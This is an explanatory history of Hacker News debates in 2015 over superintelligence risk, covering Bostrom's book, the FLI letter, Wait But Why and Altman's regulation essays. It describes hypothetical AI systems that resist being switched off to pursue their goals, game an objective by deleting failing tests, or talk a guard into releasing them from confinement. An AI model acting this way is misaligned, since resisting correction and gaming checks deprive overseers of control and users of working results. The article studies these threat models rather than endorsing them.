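# Hacker News and AI risk in 2015, from the FLI letter to OpenAI

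## Hacker News and the case for AI risk at the start of 2015

Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion site read mainly by programmers and start-up founders. Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, launched it in February 2007. Y Combinator (YC), the start-up investment firm he co-founded, owns it. In 2015 its users argued repeatedly over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Arguments broke out when researchers published an open letter on AI in January, when YC's president, Sam Altman, called for regulation soon afterwards, and when Altman helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in December. Many of the points users made were older than these events, and a good number came from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

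### How the site works

Anyone with an account can submit a link or a question. A submission and its comments make up a thread. Replies nest beneath the comment they answer, so a single objection may start its own debate several levels down. Users who like a submission can give it upvotes, which count as its points.

Hacker News ranks stories mostly by points and age. According to its FAQ, the basic formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since it was posted, and the site ranks comments in a thread the same way. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) reports that programmers call the exponent "gravity". An old story needs many more points than a new one to hold the same place, and most stories sink within a day or so.

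A story also falls faster when users flag it, when software demotes it because the discussion looks overheated, when its site carries a penalty, or when moderators step in. In a thread on Hacker News (2014) that October, users discussed a blogger's figures, which seemed to show that the algorithm penalized stories about social issues. A reply on behalf of the site denied this and attributed the effect mostly to user flags and to software that detects voting rings, groups who upvote one another's links. Rank is therefore a poor measure of how many readers cared about a subject, and points and comment counts are better but still rough.

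Daniel Gackle ran the moderation in 2015. Graham (2014), in *Meet the People Taking over Hacker News*, had put Gackle in charge of the community after Gackle had done most of that work for 18 months. Users also did a large share of the moderation. Anyone with 30 karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) could flag a comment, and Altman (2014), in *An Update on Hacker News*, reported that it now took fewer flags to kill one. Altman also reported that traffic had risen about 30% in six months. Boing Boing's *Hacker News, "a community for Ex-Redditors"* had earlier given a figure of 1.6 million page views a day. In April 2015, during the debate about AI, Altman (2015) announced a new rule in *New Hacker News Guideline*, asking users to "avoid gratuitous negativity". The rule left room to criticize people who worried about AI, but less room to sneer at them.

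Altman's name on these announcements matters because two of the disputes of 2015 concerned his own projects, OpenAI and his essays on regulation. Graham had named him as YC's next president in February 2014, in *Recent Posts By Paul Graham*. In September 2015 Altman (2015), in *Two HN Announcements*, moved Hacker News out of YC's investment branch and promised it full editorial independence. Gackle, the chief moderator, would report directly to Altman, who was also a party to the disputes. The site's present policy is to moderate less when YC is the topic. This assurance comes from the site's owner, but it is public, and users who doubted it could say so in the threads.

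### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom, a philosopher, was the founder and director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

The case begins with the claim that such a machine is possible. Brains are physical systems that produce intelligence, so a physical system can do it. There is also little reason to think that human brains are near the limit. Bostrom suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that niche by getting there first. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, adds that evolution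 had little time to work between our hominid ancestors and us. The gain in intelligence may therefore have been small in absolute terms, yet it turned a minor mammal into the species on which many others now depend. A machine might likewise matter a great deal without being very far ahead of us.

The book drew on surveys of AI experts to estimate when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Hogarth's *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* gives the survey figures as a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. "Human-level" meant able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that the respondents had little confidence in any particular date.

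Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve its final goals. Very different final goals share the same instrumental ones. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Getting more metal, energy and computing power would help it make more, and so would staying switched on. It can therefore resist its operators without fearing death or craving power. In a second example, the final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware to do it.

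Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is his answer to the objection that anything so clever would see that this is a stupid thing to do. It holds that how good a system is at reaching goals is separate from which goals it has, so in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Quillette (2024) illustrates the thesis with a superintelligence that counts the grains of sand on a beach. GiveWell added that the machine in these stories pursues the goal its makers actually gave it, even though it may know perfectly well what they meant.

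Programmers know a small version of this problem. A program told to reduce the number of failing tests in a software project to zero could succeed by deleting the tests, which would leave the software as broken as before. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a 2014 thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, contains a grimmer case, in which an AI with the goal of increasing the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, might rearrange people's faces.

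People can fix a bad goal in a weak machine, and the last part of the argument is about why they might not get that chance with a more powerful one. If a machine becomes as good at AI research as the people who built it, it can improve its own design, and the improved version will be even better at making improvements. Software is also easy to copy. The result could be a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for people or rival systems to respond. The first project to get there would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which Quillette compares to the position of the United States in 1945 as the only country with nuclear weapons. Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and trying again, but they couldn't do that in a hard takeoff.

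Much of the argument depends on this last part, which had the least support. GiveWell pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also thought that narrower systems might change the world before general ones arrived, and that useful tools might come before agents, meaning systems that choose actions by predicting and scoring their consequences. An AI might even set its own reward to the maximum and leave the world alone. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected to Bostrom's step from human-level intelligence to near-omnipotence, and denied that building ethical behaviour into a machine was an especially hard problem.

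Bostrom had already conceded that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", one of the lines a reader copied out in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016). GiveWell called the argument highly speculative but still favoured preparing, because the risk was plausible and the stakes were enormous. That is a weaker claim than a prediction of catastrophe, and people on Hacker News who attacked the prediction often did not refute the weaker claim.

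### The warnings of 2014 and the AI of 2014

Most people first heard the argument from celebrities. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in 2014. That October, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported his worry about a machine that improves itself while pursuing a goal harmful to humanity. On October 24 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that some regulatory oversight might be needed, perhaps international (Live Science's *Elon Musk*). The line that spread most widely was "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," which CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, printed in full. The physicist Stephen Hawking had published an essay on AI that spring, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial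 intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. In December he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" when asked about the new software in his speech system (BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) adds his reasoning that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

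Existing AI was a long way from this. A *Wired* article quoted in *You Don't Have to Be Google to Build an Artificial Brain* (Durusau, 2014) reported that Google had used 16,000 machines to build a system that could pick out cats in YouTube videos and was twice as accurate as any earlier system at recognising objects in pictures. The method, deep learning, trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. Language was harder for AI than images. In February 2014 a user commenting on Hacker News' *The Stupidity of Computers* (2014) (181 points, 94 comments) cited as progress a program that read the web and sorted facts with 87% accuracy, but conceded that it could not handle a word that names several things. The following January, in the thread on Hacker News' *'Soft' Artificial Intelligence Is Suddenly Everywhere* (2015) (124 points, 56 comments), someone asked where the *Wall Street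 Journal* had been for 30 years, because rule-based programs had been making money since the 1980s. Readers like these saw AI as a familiar field with a history of overselling.

### How users met the book

Hacker News users had begun discussing *Superintelligence* before the American edition was out. The third-party site Hacker News Books collects comments that name the book, with their dates but not their scores, so the collection shows which arguments people made but not how many users agreed. It also overrepresents people who liked the book, since people often name a book to recommend it.

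The first reactions to Bostrom's book were slight. On September 2, 2014, one user had started it and was "quickly getting bored". On September 20, another called it the most interesting book they had found on the subject. By September 30, users were arguing about paperclips. One thought the scenario silly because an AI able to conquer the world would surely know how many paperclips people need, and would see that killing the customers defeats the purpose. The orthogonality thesis is meant to answer this objection, and the user admitted to not having read the book. The same day, someone else quoted Bostrom's reply that an algorithm "just does what it does", however absurd its actions look to us.

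A better objection came up on January 30, 2015, in an exchange preserved in HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Superintelligence*. The critic wrote that the paperclip machine has a single objective and that nobody sensible would build one. Anyone who could tell a machine to make paperclips and expect it to understand, the critic argued, could also tell it not to wreck the ecosystem. The defender answered that the story shows only that a modest goal does not guarantee modest effects, and that the real danger is failures the designers did not foresee. Both had a point, because extra constraints help, but only against harms that somebody thought to list.

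Other critics objected that nobody knew how to build general AI. "There is no path, no one has a path", one wrote on March 4, 2015, adding that this included the researchers trying to build it. The same complaint runs through a long exchange, probably from the first half of 2015, in which a critic asked what hardware such a machine would need. Another user compared the whole discussion to writing traffic rules for flying cars, and a reply pointed out that people were already debating such rules for drones. Someone else argued that the designers of email's basic protocol never considered that sending millions of messages would cost almost nothing, and that by the time spam arrived it was too late to change the design. For programmers, this was probably a more persuasive case for early planning than anything about the Solar System. But it doesn't show that general AI is coming, and people could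 still write filters after spam arrived, whereas nobody would be left to respond after extinction.

The fullest dismissal by someone who had read Bostrom's book dates from April 19, 2015. This reader had picked it up on Musk's recommendation and kept going only because Bostrom admitted in the preface that he might be wrong. They expected special-purpose, "plant-like" systems that would take in huge amounts of information and give ingenious answers, but have no motive to take over anything. They thought the dangers worth attention were personal data and the power of a Facebook or a Google to sway an election. Their view is close to GiveWell's doubt about tools and agents, but they reached it four months earlier and held it with much more confidence.

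On March 2, 2015, one user called Bostrom's book good and worth reading but described his analysis as "such a mess", and concluded that if this was the state of collective knowledge, the subject plainly needed more work. Not all the recommenders were neutral. One who had praised the book in December 2014 disclosed having done mathematics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had studied the risks of superintelligence for years.

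By May people were using Bostrom's book as a reference point to explain the news. A comment on May 8 described "a new wave of fear of strong AI" that came from Bostrom's writings and that Musk had helped to spread. Another, on May 17, said Bostrom had written the book that had reportedly alerted Musk. Neither user gave an opinion of the book. On June 18 someone reassured a worried user that "you are not alone in your fears" and recommended the book as a good reference.

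Many of the commenters who brought up the book knew it only secondhand. Between August 2014 and December 2015, five commenters in the collection, including people on both sides, said outright that they had not read it or had not read it yet. The last of them, on December 18, 2015, doubted that anyone had settled whether a superhuman AI would threaten human existence, and said they had the book on their shelf and might read it over the holiday.

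## January: the research letter, Musk's grant, Gates and Wait But Why

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". FLI was a non-profit less than a year old, and its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The guests were AI researchers from universities and companies, and people who had been writing about superintelligence for years. Many of them signed an open letter, which FLI released soon afterwards.

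### What the letter asked for

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories noted that AI had recently done well at tasks such as recognising speech and classifying images. They said small improvements were now worth a lot of money, which would attract more investment, and they thought AI might help to end disease and poverty. They recommended research into making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The closest they came to a warning was a mention of "potential pitfalls". They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, propose any law, or use the word "superintelligence".

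Someone who saw only the headlines could have got a different impression. Slashdot, another site for programmers, discussed the letter on January 12 under the title *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*. One highly rated reply joked that newborn AIs now had a full list of the people they needed to kill. Cecilia Tilli, who signed the letter, described it more accurately in a Slate essay, *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, as a request to change research priorities. The letter did not ask for a halt, though FLI did later. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

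The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Tegmark drafted with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the researcher Daniel Dewey. Some of the problems it listed were already practical. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits even though they had prevented as many deaths, so lawyers needed to work out who should be liable. Another item was verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers had done this for a small operating-system kernel, but it is much harder for a system that keeps learning after it is built. The document also proposed work on systems that would not try to avoid being shut down or given a new purpose, an item that comes directly from Bostrom's point about staying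 switched on.

By January 11, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). When *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later that year, the editor put the total at nearly 7,000. FLI's page now says "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on the counter above it. The first count is the most useful guide to what researchers thought, because the later totals include members of the public.

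### Musk's $10 million

On January 15 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme. In the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical AI research and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk was one of CSER's advisers, so it was a sympathetic source.

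FLI awarded the money by competition, and applicants did not need a university post. They first submitted a short proposal, and those who passed the initial review had until May 17 to write a full one. On July 1, as planned, FLI announced 37 awards totaling about $7 million, chosen from nearly 300 applications. It planned to start paying the winners in September. They included a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, as well as work on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI, and on human control of weapons.

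Musk's pledge was very large for work on AI risk, though tiny by the technology industry's standards. GiveWell found that MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so the pledge equaled about five years of their combined spending.

### Urban's two posts

Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why, explained big subjects at great length with stick-figure drawings. On January 22, Urban published *The AI Revolution* (2015), the first of two posts on superintelligence. He explained in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) that it had taken three weeks because the research had convinced him that AI was "by far THE most important topic for our future". The second post followed on January 27. *The AI Revolution*, a post of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Urban's first post had 22,000 shares by then. Its author expected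 Urban's to be the standard popular introduction for the next few years.

Urban began with the pace of change. He wrote that a man brought from 1750 to 2015 might die of shock, but that the same man would have to go back to around 12,000 BC to find someone who would be as shocked by 1750. Urban took his explanation from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argued that more advanced societies advance faster, so each leap takes less time than the last. People who forecast the next 30 years from the previous 30, Urban concluded, will therefore underestimate how much will change.

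He then distinguished narrow AI, which does one thing such as playing chess, from general AI, which can do whatever a person can, and from superintelligence. Only narrow AI existed in 2015. General AI would need enough computing power, and Urban used Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. A Chinese supercomputer had already passed that figure, and on Kurzweil's trend a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2025. General AI would also need the right software. Researchers might get that by copying the brain, by imitating evolution, or by building a computer that could do AI research and improve itself. If such a computer worked, it might soon surpass human intelligence.

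Urban took his dates from the same survey as Bostrom, in which scientists gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The World Economic Forum had noted in December that they strongly expected it this century. They also gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty. Urban chose 20 years as a reasonable guess between the two, which put superintelligence at 2060. The survey was less solid than these figures make it sound, because only 170 of the 549 people invited had replied. Many of those 170 were recruited through conferences on general AI, whose participants were more likely than most to expect it.

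In the second Wait But Why post, *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), Urban pictured every species walking along a balance beam, from which 99.9% have so far fallen into extinction. Bostrom calls extinction an attractor state, meaning that species tend to fall into it and never come back. He believes immortality is another, and Urban put it on the other side of the beam. Urban thought a superintelligence would probably push humanity off one side or the other. This is the weakest step in the posts, because the survey respondents gave a roughly neutral result a 17% chance and nothing in the argument rules it out.

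Luke Muehlhauser (2015) responded to Urban in May with *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. He had signed the FLI letter as MIRI's executive director and agreed with the posts in general, but he thought many details were wrong or needed qualifying. He wrote that it was heavily disputed whether progress is speeding up. It might be speeding up in computing but not in energy or transport, and several economists thought that innovation as a whole had slowed. Urban had also described each advance in narrow AI as another brick in the road to general AI, but Muehlhauser expected many of them to be dead ends. He added that general AI didn't strictly require a computer as powerful as a brain, because a better design might need less computing power. The first correction matters most because it undermines the most memorable part of the posts, the example of the man from 1750, though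 the rest of Urban's argument doesn't depend on it.

### Gates on Reddit

On January 28, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates answered questions from the public on Reddit. Someone asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic would help by limiting what the machines could learn. Quartz printed his reply in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. Gates did not address encryption, but wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

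One of those people was Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft's research arm. Rawlinson (2015) reported for the BBC the next day that Horvitz had said he "fundamentally" did not see AI as a threat. Horvitz had also signed the FLI letter, which was consistent with his view because a person can want research on making AI reliable without expecting a catastrophe. Gates, who did expect trouble, was not among the letter's prominent signatories.

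### Was AI too primitive to worry about?

Researchers in the field replied that Gates had no idea how limited the technology was. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* quoted a researcher saying that people in the field would be "baffled" if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, told the magazine that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. A system can be very good at a task without any drive of its own.

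Hacker News users had discussed similar questions on January 17, two days after Musk's pledge, in the thread on "soft" AI. That thread was about a newspaper article on useful, narrow systems, not the letter. One user complained that nobody was seriously working on general AI, which had always been just around the corner in the 1960s to 1980s computer books they grew up on. Someone replied that researchers had tried, but the problem was hard. Another reply quoted Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who had predicted in 2007 that AI would need "a lot of computation and not so much clever algorithms", and that it was closer than people thought.

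In the best argument for pessimism in that thread, one user wrote that no physical property makes something a cup, only the fact that people call it one. Human intelligence, the user argued, may be a huge tangle of such special cases, which evolution took millions of years to assemble. Programmers would have to reproduce the whole tangle or find far more computing power than they were likely to have for a long time. Another user answered that people learn the word by seeing a lot of cups and working out the pattern, and that neural networks could already do this for some problems. A third doubted that this would extend to "a useless activity" or "something to help a thirsty person not dehydrate". The optimists were right on this point. Large networks trained on enormous amounts of text now handle phrases like these easily, mostly because of more data and computation, much as Page had expected.

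The thread also discussed programming. One user asked where the AI was in programmers' own tools, and got a long answer about loops. Proving that a loop works requires a statement that stays true on every pass. People find this statement without noticing, but a machine has to search for it, and the user who answered thought that search was beyond existing AI for real programs. Another user pointed to methods that already worked on simple examples. Both were fair descriptions of 2015. By 2026, the evaluation group METR was measuring AI progress by how long a software task would take a human expert.

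Urban had said himself that only narrow AI existed, so the objection that AI was "too primitive" disputed only his dates. It was even weaker against the letter, since much of the attached research concerned systems that already worked. One commenter on January 17 described the problem well without mentioning FLI. The commenter wrote that neural networks had looked like a dead end in the 1980s and were now doing useful work, although they had hardly changed except in size. But even when a network worked, the commenter added, nobody could really explain how.

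### Celebrities, curves and drones

*Popular Science*'s headline also contrasted famous worriers with people who knew the field. The contrast is fair for Gates, Musk and Hawking, none of whom was an AI researcher, but not for the letter's signatories. The first name on FLI's list is Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the second is Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main American society. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind also signed, as did LeCun, one of the experts on the other side of the headline's contrast. Their signatures are evidence for the letter's modest request, but not for Musk's talk of demons. By calling for more research, they were also asking for money for their own field, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence.

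Urban's curves were easier to criticise. In the Boing Boing forum thread *“The Road to Superintelligence,” meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, a reader told futurists to "read up on S curves", arguing that nearly every exponential trend runs into a natural limit. MetaFilter users discussed the posts on February 12 in *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), where someone shared a version of Urban's text that an automatic summariser had cut by 99%.

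Urban did cover S-curves. Following Kurzweil, he wrote that each technology grows slowly, then fast, and then levels off, and that overall progress continues because a new technology takes over. A Hacker News commenter in the January 17 thread described an example without having Urban in mind. Processors had stopped getting much faster, so engineers were using more of them at once: "If we can't build faster, we'll build more." This doesn't guarantee that a replacement will always turn up. But the S-curve objection doesn't establish when the curve will bend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, gives two examples. Official energy forecasts predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but solar power kept growing. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's measurements of AI ability,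 and the next model released was above the curve. According to the essay, all such curves do flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone is analysing them.

Some users cared more about what existing technology might do. When a commenter on January 17 looked forward to drones that could identify and track most objects in view, somebody replied, "Shoot the terrorist." Others mentioned farming and search and rescue. In a longer reply, a commenter argued that armed drones were inevitable because voters dislike losing soldiers, and that armies should be more careful about using them for that reason. People who thought money should go to problems like this had a good case against Urban, who wrote mainly about extinction and immortality, but a much weaker one against FLI. FLI's research document covered jobs, privacy and weapons, and FLI funded work on some of these with Musk's grant.

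### How far off was it?

The most important disagreement in January was about timing. If superintelligence was a century away, even people who accepted Bostrom's argument could reasonably leave the problem to later generations. Gates's "few decades" began only once machines were doing many people's jobs, so his timeline was longer than it looks. Urban based his 2060 estimate on a survey and a guess. Sceptics could point out that AI researchers had promised too much before. Muehlhauser (2016) later found that the worst hype about human-level AI dated from 1956 to 1973. The boom of the early 1980s had been more about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Past failures were therefore a reason for caution, but the field had not been promising human-level AI every decade.

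Forecasters in 2026 still disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will surpass human experts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress a great deal. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a panel's estimates of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047.

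The gap is partly due to the different questions the two groups answered. An AI could replace the best AI researchers before it could outdo a good lawyer, accountant and translator all at once. The panel also answered in April and May, half a year before the AI Futures Project shortened its forecast. But the two groups still disagree about how quickly the first achievement would lead to the rest, which is the old argument about a hard takeoff. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is weak evidence for such an exact date.

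The panel's 2050 is later than the 2040 in Urban's survey, but experts have not necessarily become more doubtful, because the earlier question asked only about doing most jobs as well as a typical person, which is easier. Urban's 2060 was a decent guess if the panel is right, but about thirty years too late if the AI Futures Project is right. In that second case, machines will become dangerous very soon after they take jobs, not decades later as Gates expected.

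## February to July: Altman's call for regulation and the autonomous weapons letter

The signatories of the January letter had asked for research rather than laws. Two proposals over the next six months went further. Altman, whose firm owned Hacker News, wanted governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. In July, more than a thousand AI researchers called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Both proposals would restrict software, which is easy to copy and hard to inspect from outside. Critics therefore raised much the same objections to both, arguing that nobody could say exactly what the rule would cover and that the people most worth stopping would ignore it.

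### Jobs and bombs

In *The Software Revolution*, an essay that reached Hacker News on February 16, Altman (2015) argued that people had learned the wrong lessons from two earlier technologies. The first was the factory. The Industrial Revolution created a lot of jobs because its machines needed huge numbers of people to run them, but Altman thought this was an anomaly. He wrote that technology usually creates wealth and destroys jobs, and that software would do the same. He expected people to find new things to do, but he didn't expect software by itself to be good for median wages. He thought governments could redistribute the money, but people would still need something fulfilling to do. He had no plan for that and thought planning was almost impossible because the new jobs would be so unlike the old ones.

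The other technology was the atomic bomb. A bomb is hard to build mainly because enriching uranium takes enormous amounts of energy, which in practice has required a nation's resources. Altman thought AI and synthetic biology would be different. A few hundred people with laptops in an ordinary office, in any country, might be enough to build an AI that could end human life. He did not believe governments could outlaw the knowledge or stop progress. He wanted some sensible legal safeguards and a lot of work to keep well-meaning people ahead, so that a good AI could stop a bad one.

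The argument about jobs depends on what technology "usually" does, and Altman gave little evidence for that. Farming, which he counted as one of the three great technological revolutions, kept most people in work for thousands of years. His comparison with the bomb has held up less well. The companies that build the leading AI systems train them in data centres full of specialised chips, at a cost that few organisations can afford. This makes AI more like uranium than Altman expected, and it helps regulators, because a data centre is easier to find than a laptop. But a trained system is a file that a thief can copy.

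### Altman's reasons for fear

On February 25 Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He had planned to write only about what to do, but readers of his drafts convinced him that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. He called superintelligence "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI) because he thought "artificial" made it sound unreal or not very good. He wrote that SMI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

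Most of Altman's reasons came from Bostrom, whose book he recommended. He compared the indifference of Bostrom's machines to ours when we wash our hands, killing bacteria without wishing them harm. He wrote that most AI programs have a "fitness function", a score they are built to maximise, and that somebody would probably write one that rewarded surviving and reproducing. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach a high score in ways their programmers did not predict.

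Altman was less careful about how fast machine intelligence would progress. *Machine intelligence, part 1* describes progress as a "double exponential", because computers and human-written programs improve exponentially and self-improving software will too. But multiplying two exponentials gives another exponential. If each doubles every year, their product quadruples every year, going 4, 16, 64, 256. A true double exponential, such as 2 to the power of 2^t, goes 4, 16, 256, 65,536, because its growth rate also grows exponentially. Self-improving software might improve this way for a while, but Altman gave no reason to think it would. He did allow that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

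Another weak argument concerned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large, old universe. One of Altman's favourite explanations was that every species eventually builds machines that wipe it out, and that the machines then make themselves undetectable "for some reason". That reason is hard to supply, because a machine that killed its makers to gather resources ought to be easier to see than they were.

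Altman conceded that most people in the field thought SMI was many years away, and that the previous 40 years had brought little progress on learning or creativity. But he thought people discounted the progress that had been made. Once a program could play chess or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they decided that the problem had never been very hard. He also suspected that human intelligence might come from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power, because human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do far more. "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away," he wrote.

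In a footnote to *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman suggested how to estimate the date. He assumed that a brain has 100 trillion connections and that the average neuron fires five times a second, which comes to about 500 trillion signals a second. If each signal counts as one calculation, the total is a twentieth of the figure Urban had taken from Kurzweil a month earlier, so estimates of this kind were very rough. The footnote is better on software, where Altman named unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data, as a weak point and probably a critical part of the answer. Large language models later got most of their ability in roughly this way, by predicting the next word of ordinary text.

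### Five proposals

Altman had promised the second essay for the next day, but it came out the following week. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), dated March 6, places it in that week. The headline was a little unfair, because Altman listed what regulation should involve, which Musk had not done when he mentioned regulatory oversight in October.

He was an unlikely person to write one. In an earlier post on economic growth, Altman had complained that it took $2.5 billion and ten years to bring a new drug to market, and that four companies he worked with had at least partly left the United States in 2014, mostly because of regulation. Even there, however, he had made an exception for AI, where he wanted "a lot more" regulation. Now he argued that every government should regulate SMI, and that the United States would need a new agency to do it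 because the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He had two dangers in mind. People might misuse machine intelligence, for example to attack financial markets or air traffic control, or an SMI might act unpredictably without anyone intending it. Altman made five proposals:

1. Governments should look for groups anywhere in the world that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, but should not have to disclose how.
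2. Developers should have to guard against accidents. Past "a certain checkpoint", they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
3. The first SMI should have to follow three rules. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It must detect other SMIs under development but do nothing about them. Otherwise it must have no effect on the world.
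4. Groups that comply should get plenty of research funding, especially for work on safety.
5. Governments should have a longer-term framework for working out how people can live safely and happily alongside SMI. The most optimistic version Altman could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

The first two proposals are ordinary regulation, like inspecting a chemical plant. Altman had doubts about the second, which he expected to prevent only accidental errors because humans would "always be the weak link". He cited the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a confined AI tries to talk its guard into letting it out.

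The third proposal is much stranger. Altman was trying to stop the first SMI from using the decisive advantage Bostrom had described, but a machine with no effect on the world would be useless. It could not cure a disease, and under a strict reading it could not even report a rival it had detected. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules and called for research on them. Until somebody did that research, no company could comply with the third proposal, even if a government made it law.

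### Could anyone regulate it?

Altman expected "Internet commentators" to complain that his proposals were not nearly specific enough, and he agreed. His vaguest term was "checkpoint". A law against SMI has to apply before SMI exists, so it needs a way to measure how close a project is, which he did not offer. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*, published the same day as the essay, shows how hard this is. It explained SMI as machines that can get smarter on their own and have more computing power than humans in many capacities. A law with that definition would have covered plenty of harmless programs in 2015, such as good spam filters, which learned from data and could calculate faster than any person.

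Another objection was that rules would favor anyone willing to break them, since a careful company would stop for a code review while a reckless one went ahead. Altman answered in March that the winner would more likely be a large group of very smart people with a lot of money than a lone programmer in a garage. Investors and big technology companies do not want to break major laws, so regulators could reach such a group through its funding. This is a good answer, but it doesn't fit well with what he wrote in February about a few hundred people with laptops anywhere in the world. If that had been right, regulators would have had little hope of finding them all. The cost of training has since made the March answer the better one.

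Regulation works less well across borders. Some people feared that American rules would mean the first SMI was built somewhere else. Altman replied that "a little bit of regulation" would not cancel out the lead and talent of American companies. But his second proposal could have meant human approval of every round of self-improvement, which would be a substantial restriction. In an earlier post about China, he had written that it and the United States would be the world's superpowers for some time and should try to cooperate. An agreement between them would have answered the objection better than an American head start, which might not last, but his essay included only a general wish that every government would pass similar rules.

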